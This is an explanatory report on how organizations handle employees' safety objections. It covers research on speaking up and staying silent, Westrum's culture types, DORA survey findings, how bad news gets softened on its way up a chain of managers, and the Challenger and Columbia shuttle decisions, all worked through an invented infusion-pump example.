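# How engineering cultures treat people who raise safety objections

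## What a safety objection is and who raises one

A safety objection is a statement by someone inside an organization that a product, plan or decision could cause serious harm, and that the organization should change, delay or stop it. Engineers, testers, reviewers and safety staff raise such objections in most industries that build things, from aircraft and medical devices to software and AI models. Psychologists, economists and accident investigators have studied whether people speak up, whether the warning reaches whoever decides, and what happens to the person who gave it. In this report, an engineering culture is the set of habits that engineers and their managers have for raising and handling safety objections.

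In an invented example of a safety objection, Ruth writes control software for an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A new version of the software is due out in nine days. She reruns an old test, cutting the power and restarting the pump 400 times. After three of the restarts, the pump runs at the wrong rate. Nobody asked her to run the test, and she could blame the test rig and say nothing. Instead she tells her manager what she saw and asks him to delay the release by two weeks while she looks for the cause.

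Ruth first had to notice the failures and take them as a sign of danger. Then she had to speak. Now somebody has to hear her, and her manager may pass her numbers up unchanged, soften them into "a minor restart issue", or leave them out. Meanwhile, her colleagues form a view of her as careful, difficult, or naive about deadlines. At a pay review months later, she may get a reward, nothing, or retaliation, which means harm done to a person at work because they raised a concern. Things can go wrong at any of these stages, and an organization may handle one well and the next badly. For example, a company with a hotline for every kind of worry can still deny promotions to the people who use it.

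### Voice, silence and whistleblowing

Organizational psychologists call what Ruth did "voice", which means speaking up at work about problems or improvements when nobody requires it. *Speaking up to prevent harm*, a 2019 review of 48 articles by Noort, Reader and Gillespie, traces the idea to Albert Hirschman, who asked in 1970 why some people leave a declining organization while others stay loyal or complain. The review treats "safety voice", speaking up to prevent physical harm, as a special case. Safety voice covers fewer subjects than ordinary voice, but more people can use it, including patients and passers-by. The law sometimes requires and protects it. If nobody speaks up about a danger, someone may get hurt soon afterwards, which is seldom true when nobody suggests a smoother procedure.

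Ruth's request, like nearly all safety objections, is prohibitive voice, which warns of harm or asks for something to stop. If she had proposed a better restart test for next year's pumps, that would have been promotive voice, which offers a new idea or improvement. *Safety voice concept clean-up* (Paul, Pilbeam and Smallwood, 2025) reviewed 86 studies of safety voice and noted that listeners may take prohibitive voice less well than promotive voice, even when the speaker has good intentions.

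Silence means withholding a concern one has and could state, so an engineer who never noticed the failures is not silent in this sense. Some of the studies that Paul and colleagues reviewed put voice and silence at the two ends of one scale, with "muted" voice in between. For example, Ruth might have remarked at the end of a meeting that restarts were "a bit flaky". An investigator could later find that she had mentioned the problem but that nobody could have acted on what she said.

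Dissent is a broader term that means open disagreement with a decision or majority view on any subject. An engineer who argues against the color of the pump's screen is dissenting but not raising a safety objection. Someone can also raise a safety objection before there is anything to dissent from, as Ruth would have done if nobody had yet fixed the release date.

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting errors or disagreeing, without being punished or humiliated. It describes the team rather than the person speaking. Amy Edmondson's studies of teams did much to popularize the term. Psychological safety is different from product safety, though the two are easily confused. A team whose members talk freely to each other can still build a dangerous pump if none of them knows enough about restarts.

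Whistleblowing is when a current or former member of an organization discloses wrongdoing or danger to someone, inside or outside it, who can act on the information. Paul and colleagues place it at the most formal end of a range in which people talk first, then file an incident report, and turn to higher authorities when those routes have failed. The term has no sharp boundary, but few people would call Ruth's talk with her manager whistleblowing, while a letter to the medical device regulator would plainly count.

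Paul and colleagues found that 78% of the 86 studies they reviewed dealt only with spoken voice, and 77% looked only at the speaker. Only 5%, all in medicine, looked solely at the recipient, so there is much less evidence about safety listening, the way recipients respond to an objection. Fifty-three of the studies were in medical settings. None of the other 33 focused on senior managers, and the only one whose listed industries include technology also covered service and construction work. Much of what psychologists know about speaking up therefore comes from hospital wards, cockpits and building sites, and applying it to a software company requires an extra inference.

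### The engineer who objects unasked and the reviewer whose job it is

Ruth is a line engineer, which means the company pays her to build the pump. Suppose Omar is a safety reviewer at the same company. He belongs to a safety function, the staff assigned to find, assess or limit risks in what others build. His signature is a gate, meaning the pump cannot ship without it. If Omar had found the same three failures, he might have objected in the same words as Ruth, but from a different position.

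The concept of voice fits her better than Omar, because Noort and colleagues describe voice as optional behavior outside the job role, and raising objections is part of Omar's job. Paul and colleagues found no agreement on whether safety voice is discretionary. Of their 86 studies, 15 defined it that way, five allowed that law or regulation may require it in some situations, and more than half did not address the question. Findings about what moves people to volunteer a concern may not apply to someone who has to state one every week.

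The risks also differ, though this is inferred from the two jobs, not measured. Ruth risks little at first by staying quiet, because nobody knows she had a concern. If she speaks up, she steps outside her task, delays her colleagues and opposes the man who writes her performance review. Her objection may be the one thing people remember about her that year. Omar takes a risk if he stays quiet, because investigators will ask for his sign-off after an accident. A single objection from him surprises no one. But because objecting is his job, colleagues may come to discount his warnings as what a reviewer would say anyway, or to think of him as a blocker, a person or team they see mainly as a cause of delay. Management can also respond to Omar in ways that would hardly affect Ruth, such as shrinking his team, consulting it late or taking away the gate.

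Many people fall between the two. A tester on a product team is responsible for looking for faults but has the same manager as Ruth. In such cases, the job title is less informative than whether anyone asked for the person's judgment and who decides their pay.

### The duty to the public

Even Ruth is not entirely free to stay silent if she takes her profession's rules seriously. Most engineering societies put the public first in their codes of ethics. The Scientific American opinion piece *When Engineers Become Whistleblowers* quotes the first canon of one American society: "Engineers shall hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public." "Paramount" ranks this duty above the others, including duties to an employer. The piece adds that the professional engineers' society long ago told its members to report safety violations to outside authorities if they find no recourse at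 work.

The same society's code also requires engineers to serve each employer or client as a faithful agent or trustee, and to keep the employer's information confidential unless the law or the code itself says otherwise. These duties usually agree with the duty to protect the public, because the employer also wants a safe pump. They conflict once Ruth's manager has listened to her and decided to ship. The code puts the public first, but her employer controls her salary, which is why Scientific American describes engineers as balancing professional ethics against "occupational survival".

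The canon also sets no threshold, so Ruth cannot use it to decide whether three bad restarts in 400 are enough, or how sure she must be before she goes over her manager's head. It binds only people who accept the code through membership or a license, and a programmer or machine-learning researcher may have neither.

### Westrum's three cultures

What happens to Ruth after she speaks depends a good deal on where she works. The sociologist Ron Westrum, who studied accidents in fields such as aviation and healthcare, sorted organizations by how information moves through them, especially information that something is wrong. In his account, leaders shape this flow because staff learn what their leaders care about by watching whom those leaders reward and punish, and behave accordingly.

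Westrum called the first type pathological. Its leaders care about personal power, and people hoard information or use it against rivals. Leaders of the bureaucratic type care about rules and departmental territory, and news travels through the standard channels whether or not those are fast enough. The generative type is built around the mission, and information goes to whoever needs it. DORA's *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from a Google research program on software delivery, describes how pathological organizations punish messengers, bureaucratic ones neglect them, and generative ones train them. Training, as DORA explains it, means wanting people to bring bad news and making it safe to do so.

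At a pathological company, Ruth's manager might ask who told her to run that test. A bureaucratic company would give her a form, which would reach the right committee a week after the release. At a generative company, somebody would rerun the test with her that afternoon. Westrum also arranged the possible responses to a sign of trouble on a scale: suppressing it, containing it or managing its publicity, fixing the fault locally, fixing it everywhere it might occur, and inquiring into its causes. For the pump, a local fix would mean patching this version, and a wider one would mean checking every other pump that runs the same restart code.

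The bureaucratic case deserves more attention than its mild name suggests, because people can be polite to objectors without using what they say. Nobody there harms Ruth, and she may have no complaint about how people treated her, but the pump still ships with the fault.

Westrum acknowledged that his scheme had support from many case studies but few systematic tests. He thought the link between culture and performance was statistical, and he noted that a unit can differ sharply from the organization around it.

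### What the software surveys measure

DORA turned the typology into six statements for people who build and run software. The statements cover whether people actively seek information, share responsibilities, collaborate across functions, treat failures as chances to improve the system and welcome new ideas, and whether they can bring bad news without being punished. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral, and the average is the team's culture score.

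Only the last of these is directly about Ruth. Averaging makes sense because answers to the six statements tend to move together, but it can hide a low answer to the one about messengers. A respondent who gives that statement a 2 and the other five a 6 scores about 5.3, well on the generative side. The wording has also varied. Several statements in the guide begin "On my team", whereas DORA's *Survey Questions* for its core model refer to "my organization". An engineer who trusts her team but fears a vice president would answer the two versions differently.

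DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (2022) found that culture predicted whether an organization had adopted good security practices better than any technical factor did. Organizations with high-trust, low-blame cultures were 1.6 times as likely as those with low-trust, high-blame cultures to have above-average adoption of these practices. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) associated a generative, high-trust culture with 30% higher organizational performance, as rated by respondents.

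These correlations come from a single round of answers. The same person reports on the culture and the performance, so a good year can raise both ratings, and success may make a team generous as easily as the reverse. DORA states in its 2023 report that its data is not experimental. It also surveys whoever it can reach. In 2022 it recruited through email lists, social media and an online panel, and asked people to pass the survey on. The share of respondents with more than 16 years of experience fell from 41% to 13% in one year, which makes comparisons between years unreliable.

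Self-reports have weaknesses too. DORA's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) names recall bias and social desirability bias, the tendency to give the answer that sounds good. Noort and colleagues suspect that surveys overstate how often people raise safety concerns, because saying you speak up is easier than doing it. Surveys of current teams also miss people who left after a bad experience, and people who never objected can only guess what would have happened if they had. The scores are decent evidence of what current staff expect, which affects whether anyone speaks up, but they cannot establish how often messengers were in fact punished. There is also less of this evidence now, because DORA's *Survey Questions* for the 2025 report leave out the six statements. The nearest item is about whether the team encourages curiosity and questions.

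### Sincere and wrong

Ruth could be honest and careful and still be mistaken. Suppose she finds, after her two weeks, that the pump was fine and that a loose relay in the test rig had cut the power in a way no hospital socket does. Hospitals would meanwhile have kept using the old version, which had a slow alarm, so the delay itself would have put patients in some danger.

Mistakes like this are normal, because serious faults are rare and tests are imperfect. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests, ten of which concern a real danger. If the tests catch nine of the ten and also flag 5% of the 990 harmless cases, engineers will see about 58 worrying results, nine of which reflect a real danger. Someone who objected to every one of them would be wrong roughly five times in six. Objecting could still be worthwhile, because with a chance of about 15% that the danger is real, a delay that would avert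 it is justified whenever the harm would be more than about six and a half times as bad as the delay.

An objection can also be factually correct and still be overruled. Ruth's manager may accept that the fault is real, point out that a nurse has to confirm the rate before any drug flows, and ship with a warning. If no patients are harmed soon after release, that does not prove Ruth wrong. A fault that harms one patient in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of harming none of the first thousand.

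Agreement and the eventual outcome don't reliably show how an organization treats its objectors. A manager treats Ruth well if he checks her result, tells her why he is shipping anyway and holds nothing against her. He would treat her worse by granting the two weeks and then marking her down as slow in her next review.

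## Why engineers who see a danger often say nothing

Ruth could have blamed the test rig and gone home, as many people in her position would have. *A Multidimensional Conceptualization of Employee Safety Voice* (2025), a theoretical review, reports that research consistently finds silence more typical than speaking up, although no precise statistics exist on how often employees raise safety concerns. Even engineers who are brave and care about patients may stay silent, because objecting hurts them personally and soon, while the benefit is uncertain and goes mostly to strangers.

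### Weighing the cost of speaking

In the simplest version of this account, Ruth speaks if

p × r × B > C

where:

- p is the probability that the danger is real;
- r is the probability that her speaking up prevents the harm, if the danger is real;
- B is how much preventing the harm is worth to Ruth herself, including her conscience and any credit she gets;
- C is what she expects speaking to cost her, over and above what silence would cost her.

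Suppose Ruth measures everything in days of her own pay. She puts the chance of real danger at 15% and the chance that her manager will grant a delay at 40%, and she assumes that a delay would be enough to find and fix the fault. She would give up 100 days' pay to keep patients from harm, so the expected benefit of objecting is 0.15 × 0.4 × 100, or 6 days' pay. But she also sees a 20% chance of missing a raise worth 50 days' pay, which is an expected loss of 10 days' pay, and she would give up another day's pay to avoid the unpleasant meetings. The drawbacks total 11 days' pay, which is more than the benefit, so she says nothing.

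The result changes if the calculation includes everyone. Suppose the harm to patients is as bad as losing 10,000 days of Ruth's pay, and a two-week delay costs the company 500 days of her pay. If Ruth speaks, the expected benefit is 0.15 × 0.4 × 10,000, or 600. The expected cost is 211, made up of 11 for Ruth and 200 (40% of 500) for the delay. Her silence saves her 5 days' pay but leaves everyone together worse off by the equivalent of 389 days' pay. The numbers are invented, but a similar gap is likely whenever the people at risk are not the people who have to speak.

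A company can change Ruth's decision by making her less afraid of missing the raise or more confident that her manager will act. If she thought the chance of missing the raise was 5% rather than 20%, C would fall to 3.5 and she would speak. She would also speak if she thought her manager was twice as likely to act, because the left side would rise to 12. A company that promises never to punish objectors but never changes a release date has addressed only the fear of punishment.

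C may even be negative for Omar, the reviewer, because staying silent is riskier for him than objecting. If so, he has a reason to object even when p is tiny.

### What forty employees kept to themselves

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 part-time MBA students at a large urban university who worked full-time in industries such as consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and advertising. Thirty-four said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up at work.

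People most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Another 35% had kept quiet about problems with how the organization worked, or about ideas for improving it. One man at a nonprofit said that staff generally did not tell the project directors about "holes in the research process".

When the interviewers asked why they had said nothing, people described five kinds of bad result they expected, and most gave more than one reason. The last column lists the matching term in Ruth's inequality for each kind of result.

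| What people expected if they spoke | Share of the 40 | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Others would label them or think badly of them | 30% | C |
| It would damage relationships they relied on | 27.5% | C |
| It would change nothing | 25% | r |
| Someone would punish them, for example by firing them or blocking a promotion | 22.5% | C |
| It would hurt or embarrass someone else | 20% | C, if they care about that person |

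The sample is so small that the order means little, and the top two reasons are only one person apart. It is more interesting that formal punishment does not dominate the list. People feared being labeled a "troublemaker", "tattletale" or "complainer". They expected colleagues to stop trusting someone with such a label and leave them out of discussions. Without information and cooperation, the person's work would get worse and eventually their career would suffer, although nobody had decided to punish them. Ruth could reasonably fear this even at a company with an excellent anti-retaliation policy.

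People also said these results seemed more likely because of their own low rank or inexperience (32.5%), a structure or culture closed to upward communication (30%), or an unapproachable supervisor (20%).

Some had learned to keep quiet from a bad experience of their own, and others from watching colleagues. One woman in finance never raised an issue because she knew the boss had rebuffed a coworker who did. Of the 34 who had felt unable to speak up, 26 suggested that other employees knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too. Each person's silence can make the others more likely to stay silent. If five of Ruth's colleagues have seen odd restarts and nobody has mentioned them, she may conclude that the restarts are harmless and lower her estimate of p, while her colleagues do the same because she has said nothing.

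Milliken and colleagues compared the decision to an expected-utility calculation like the inequality above, but thought the comparison left out emotion. Frightened people more easily recall things that match their fear, so they may overestimate the chance of a bad result. Ruth's estimate of 20% could come from the same anxiety that keeps her quiet. Whether such fears are exaggerated depends on how often retaliation happens.

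Product safety was not among the eight main categories of issues that people withheld, so the findings apply only by inference to a dangerous fault in a pump. The interviewers also asked people for examples of staying silent but not for comparable examples of speaking up. People may feel the same fears when they do speak up, in which case the fears would explain less of the silence than they seem to.

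### Rules people follow without weighing anything

An engineer may stay silent without ever weighing the risks of speaking up. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, Detert and Edmondson (2011) studied beliefs about when and why speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. People take these beliefs for granted, so they seldom examine them. The researchers began with interviews at a large corporation, used a survey to see whether the same beliefs were common elsewhere, and then developed questionnaire measures of five of them in two further studies. The measures improved predictions of who would stay silent.

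*Implicit voice theories* (2012), a post on the blog From the pages, lists the five, and each could discourage Ruth from speaking. She presumes that her manager identifies with the restart code and will hear criticism of it as criticism of himself. She thinks she needs solid data or a solution before she speaks up. She would not go over his head, and she would not embarrass him, for instance by raising the fault while his own boss is in the room. She also assumes that speaking up is bad for a career.

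The rule about solid data seems especially harmful for safety objections. Nine days before the release, Ruth has three failures in 400 and doesn't know the cause. That is poor evidence by the standards of an engineering meeting, but she is unlikely to get more while a delay would still help. If she waits until she can explain the fault, the pumps may already be in hospitals. The rule is sensible for most proposals because it keeps bad ideas from wasting everyone's time, and the good ones can wait a month.

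People following these rules may not feel afraid. Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, write that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place." Ruth might honestly say afterwards that nobody intimidated her and that it just wasn't the moment, so a survey question about fear would miss her. The rules also stop people from offering ideas that could only help the company, which is hard to explain by the danger of the message alone. Edmondson describes the underlying logic as "safe is better than sorry" in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*.

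*Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) describes these beliefs as ones employees have internalized from dealing with authority over time. If that is right, Ruth may keep quiet in front of a reasonable manager because of what she learned from earlier ones. He could remove every real penalty for speaking up and still see no change for months.

Two other findings fit the cost-benefit account better. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries, and concluded that feeling powerless plays a key role in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. In Ruth's terms, people who feel powerless put r close to zero. People see acts with a high C as courageous, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Courage to Be Candid* describes a consistently negative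 correlation between how courageous people think an act at work is and how often it happens.

### Teams that report more errors

If people stay silent about problems because they are afraid or think speaking up won't help, the number of problems a team reports is a poor guide to how many it has. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes a hospital study, published in 1996, in which Amy Edmondson encountered this. She expected units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer drug errors.

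Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units every day and collecting confidential written reports. They found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, depending on the unit. In a survey, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists also answered questions about their unit. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching higher had more detected errors, with a correlation of 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched perfectly.

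Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Two findings support this explanation. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only through voluntary reports, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for errors that investigators also found in the charts. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates apart from one unit.

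If the well-led units had higher error rates only because their patients were sicker and took more drugs, they should also have had more unpreventable drug reactions. Edmondson found no relationship between those reactions and the unit characteristics she tested. But she studied only eight units, and the correlation of 0.55 between error rates and a direct survey measure of willingness to report was not statistically significant. She also stressed that nobody could separate the errors people made from the errors people detected. Her data establish that the low-scoring units' clean records were not good evidence of safety, but not that the open units were safer.

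Units within the same hospital could also treat mistakes in opposite ways, according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*. In punitive units, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake felt treated "like a two-year-old". In open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. An engineering director who hears six safety objections from one team and none from another should therefore hesitate before praising the quiet team, whose members may be afraid to object.

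In her next major study, in 1999, Edmondson gave team psychological safety its standard definition and developed a questionnaire to measure it. She surveyed 51 work teams at a manufacturing company. Teams with more psychological safety did more of what she called learning behavior, such as asking for feedback and discussing errors, and teams that did more of this performed better. Her analysis suggested that psychological safety was linked to performance through learning behavior. Team efficacy, a team's confidence that it can do its job, did not predict learning behavior once she took psychological safety into account.

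Edmondson did not control which teams had psychological safety, so, as with DORA's surveys, the teams' success may have come first. A good leader may also produce both safety and performance by different routes. Cause and effect are even harder to separate in studies of silence, because people who kept quiet about a fault have a motive to remember their boss as unapproachable. To find out whether psychological safety makes people speak up, a researcher would have to change it in some randomly chosen teams, leave the others alone, and observe what both did about a real problem.

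The management scholars Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli have raised a different doubt, that the benefits of psychological safety may level off or even reverse when the work is routine. This is plausible. A team that discusses everything and forgives everything may get less done, and Ruth's 400 restarts took hours that she could have spent on her assigned tasks. One reply is that Edmondson expressly distinguished psychological safety from permissiveness and constant good cheer, as Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* points out. That is fair, but an employee filling in a questionnaire may not make the same distinction. A stronger reply is that routine output is the wrong measure for this purpose. If Ruth's team ships slightly less each month but catches one dangerous fault in five years, its routine performance will look worse even though the company may be much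 better off.

*A Multidimensional Conceptualization of Employee Safety Voice* cites research in which speaking up more about safety predicted more reports of near misses and fewer injuries that kept people off work. One would expect this if speaking up leads to more reports and listening to those concerns prevents injuries.

### Watching people decide

In *Walking the Plank*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019) wanted to see what people do when they are worried, instead of asking them later. They told participants that the experiment was about creativity. Each person thought up uses for a wooden plank and some blocks, then helped a research assistant test ideas that a previous participant had supposedly left. One idea was to lay the plank across two chairs and use it as a bench or, in the last experiment, as a footbridge. Participants had read that the plank could carry only a small load.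 It was actually strong enough, but most participants in the first and last experiments had reason to think it was not.

In the first of three experiments, with 129 people, one group's instructions gave a load limit of 45 kilograms, and a broken plank lay in the room. Of the 50 people in this group who thought the plank would break, 29 said nothing. In a control group that saw no warning about the load, 20% raised a concern.

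The researchers then asked participants directly whether they had been concerned, since someone can expect a plank to break without minding much. In the second experiment, 16 of the 28 concerned participants kept quiet while the assistant sat down. In the third, 25 of the 51 concerned participants kept quiet while the assistant walked across a plank with a stated limit of 30 kilograms. Across both experiments, about half of the concerned participants said nothing to a stranger who seemed about to fall.

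These participants, mostly students, had no boss in the room and no raise to lose, which suggests that career worries are not the only reason people stay silent. Apparently, either the brief discomfort of contradicting a stranger was enough to keep them quiet, or they thought a short fall was not worth a fuss. In the third experiment, those who voiced their concern were less afraid of looking like a troublemaker than those who withheld it, by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale, although participants rated this fear after they had already acted. In the second, the assistant signaled to some participants that objections would be unwelcome. This made no significant difference, but an experiment with 69 people could easily miss a moderate effect.

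The comparison with questionnaires may be the most useful result for interpreting the rest of this research. Minutes after the event, 23% of participants in the second experiment and 19% in the third wrongly reported whether they had raised a concern. In the second, the errors were clearly more often false claims to have spoken up; the third showed the same tendency, but too weakly to be sure of it. In the first experiment, Noort and colleagues also used three standard survey statements about warning others of problems, and the answers had no detectable relationship with whether people had spoken up about the plank. If people misreport what they did minutes ago, their ratings of how they usually behave at work deserve caution.

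Surveys also can't distinguish an engineer who noticed nothing from one who noticed a danger and kept quiet, unless the researcher measures concern as well. The first engineer needs training or better tests, and encouraging her to speak up wouldn't help her. Even when researchers record behavior directly, they still have to decide what counts as speaking up. In one study, some participants said "No, don't do that!" while others remarked that the bridge should be safe for a kid, and the researchers counted both as speaking up.

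### Voices from the cockpit

People seem to speak up much more readily when they are in immediate danger themselves. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analyzed cockpit voice transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. Crew members raised a safety concern in all but two of the accidents. On average, about 14% of what a crew said included such a concern.

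The inequality predicts roughly this pattern. In a failing aircraft, p is close to 1 and B includes the speaker's own life, so even a large C would hardly matter. Rank still made some difference. Junior crew members spoke up less at airlines from countries where people more readily accept unequal power, and on flights where colleagues had ignored or dismissed earlier concerns. An objector learns about r from what happened to the last objection.

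Silence may still be common in aviation, despite this count. The count includes remarks by captains, who had no superior in the cockpit to fear, and a single remark was enough for a flight to be included. Some remarks came too late to help. On one flight, the copilot noted that there were a lot of birds, but the crew had no time to respond. Noort and colleagues had no recordings of normal flights or near misses, so they could not see the cases in which a warning worked, or the earlier days on which someone had a doubt and said nothing. The transcripts do show that silence does not explain every accident.

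Ruth's position differs from the crew's because she will never be attached to the pump, the patients are strangers, and no one will ever know if her delay prevents an accident. Noort had worked for the British air traffic control company before he wrote his doctoral thesis, *The Behavioural Nature of Safety Voice* (2020). The company was responsible for one serious incident in a year when it handled about 4.5 million flights. Yet people he spoke to across the aviation industry remembered times when they had been concerned and felt unable to say so.

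## How warnings weaken on the way to a decision

Suppose Ruth does tell her manager about the three bad restarts. He can't move the release date on his own, and the people who can have never seen the pump restart. They will hear about the problem through a chain of people, each with reasons to make it sound milder than it is.

### Keeping mum

Psychologists call people's reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, a name Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser made from "mum about undesirable messages". The blog Behaviour Change (2014) describes their 1970 experiment, in which participants thought they were taking part in a study of consumer preferences. Some overheard that a man called Glen Lester should phone home at once because there was very bad news for him, while others overheard that the news was good. When Lester arrived, the researchers watched whether participants told him unprompted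 and whether they gave him the whole message. Participants were more reluctant to do so when the news was bad, although he needed to make the call either way.

*On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) collects later examples. Workers at an agency for disabled people took longer to pass on a decision when it was a refusal. Other researchers found that people often distort bad news to soften it, and that they would rather send it electronically than deliver it in person. In Dibble's own experiment with 165 people, some participants had to tell a friend or a stranger his or her score on a test, which was made up. They waited longer before announcing a low score to either listener, and they questioned whether the test was any good only when the score was low. Ruth's manager might similarly say, quite sincerely, that the test rig has always been unreliable.

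Researchers disagree about why people hold back bad news. Most early studies suggested that messengers fear the recipient will think badly of them. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, found a pattern that better fitted a private fear of distressing the recipient. A 1979 field experiment, *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, also fits that explanation better. Researchers "lost" postcards on public transportation in five European cities, and in every city except Madrid, finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, although they would presumably never meet the addressee. The difference appeared only when the message was important, so higher stakes may not make people franker.

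The right remedy depends on the motive. A promise not to blame messengers would help a manager who fears for himself, but would do little for one who can't bear to upset a boss who has worked on the pump for two years.

### Bad news about software projects

Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and their colleagues have studied why bad news about software projects fails to reach executives. Senior managers may take weeks, months or even years to learn that a large project has gone wrong, according to *Why didn't somebody tell me?*. The paper reports an experiment on two possible influences: the organization's climate for bad news, and information asymmetry, which means that the person reporting knows things the boss can't easily check. Ruth's restart log is an example of this asymmetry. If she and her manager leave it out of the status report, nobody above them will know it exists.

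Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested a model in which people consider whether a problem ought to be reported and whether they are responsible for reporting it. They varied how much damage silence would cause and how much wrongdoing was involved, and both affected people's reluctance to report. Early on, a safety fault is often low on both, because nobody has done anything wrong and the damage is still hypothetical.

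Keil, Im and Mähring (2007) note in *Reporting bad news on software projects* that people who report bad news often lose face. After 14 studies, Keil (2014) concluded in *Yes Men* that executives cannot rely on project staff to report a project's status accurately.

An executive who accepts this might send in auditors. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes how that can backfire. Some project teams thought the auditors' scrutiny was unfair and useless, so they reported defensively. The auditors took this for deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the teams more defensive. Omar, the safety reviewer, could likewise end up knowing less about the pump by asking more questions.

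Even accurate reports may not help, because senior executives often ignore bad news, according to *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* in MIT Sloan Management Review. Co-author Charalambos Iacovou told Carrier Management (2014) that executives who disregard warnings risk "a climate of silence" in which employees grow even more reluctant to report.

Most of this evidence concerns projects that are late or over budget, and people in the experiments reacted to an imagined project rather than their own. People might speak more frankly when patients are in danger, though the postcards give some reason to doubt it.

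### Four mild edits

Even honest, modest softening at each step can keep a warning from changing a decision. Suppose a warning's strength runs from 0 to 100, and the chief executive will delay a release for anything above 50. Ruth's warning starts at 80. Four people pass it up the line, each weakening it by 30%, so it reaches the chief executive at about 19.

| Speaker | What they say | Strength |
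|---|---|---|
| Ruth | "After a power cut the pump can run at the wrong rate. We should delay the release." | 80 |
| Her manager | "Some restarts gave a wrong rate, so we may need to delay." | 56 |
| Head of software | "We have a restart problem and are looking into it." | 39 |
| Program director | "A few restart issues are still open." | 27 |
| Vice president | "One minor restart item, otherwise on track." | 19 |

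Each line is an acceptable paraphrase of the one above it, and nobody has lied. If one person had passed the warning on at full strength, the other three cuts of 30% would still have reduced it to 27, which is too low for the chief executive to act. If all four people had cut it by only 10%, it would have arrived at about 52 and the chief executive would have acted.

The vice president could attach Ruth's own words and numbers, or the chief executive could talk to Ruth. Either would be better than the chief executive multiplying everything she hears by four to correct for the softening, because a trivial problem that reached her unsoftened at 19 would then look as serious as Ruth's.

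### Challenger

The engineers who objected to launching the space shuttle Challenger argued with managers for hours the night before the launch and did not soften their warning. The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers reconstructed the evening in its 1986 report.

Morton Thiokol made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, whose joints relied on rubber O-rings to keep hot gas in. Cold rubber springs back slowly and may seal too late. On January 27, 1986, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers told NASA on a conference call not to launch unless the seals were at 53°F or warmer, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

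The engineers' evidence was suggestive but incomplete. The coldest flight had the worst leak past a seal, but gas had also leaked past a seal at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, could not put a number on the risk and said only that the cold was a move "away from goodness". The commission later pointed out that the people on the call had compared only the flights with seal damage. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

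Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the call and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again. Then a senior manager, Jerald Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat." Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. Thiokol then rejoined the call and recommended launching, though it had no new data. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer."

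Boisjoly testified that the engineers had been expected to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, the contractor had to prove that a launch was safe. Nobody could have proved either claim with the data available that night, so the outcome depended on who had the burden of proof.

The officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against it, or that the company's engineers still objected. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard.

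Six months before the accident, Boisjoly had warned in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and he gave his papers to the commission. By his account, managers then cut him off from NASA and from the work of redesigning the joint. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager who had argued against the launch and also testified, lost his duties too. Thiokol denied punishing them. After protests from the commission and Congress, it put McDonald in charge of the redesign. Boisjoly went on sick leave that summer with post-traumatic stress and never returned. He sued Thiokol and lost, won an award from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics. His trouble seems to have come more from telling outsiders about his objection than from raising it.

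### Columbia

Seventeen years later, engineers raised their concerns about the shuttle Columbia much more quietly. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle's left wing about 82 seconds after launch on January 16, 2003. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day but could not see what it had done to the wing, so they wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the military could have taken.

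The board counted three separate requests for images, made by different people through different contacts, but none produced a picture. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked other managers whether anyone had an official requirement for images. They knew of none, and she ended the effort. She had already told a meeting that there was not much anyone could do about the foam during the flight. In terms of Ruth's inequality, she had put r, the chance that a warning would prevent the harm, near zero. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had found the damage early enough.

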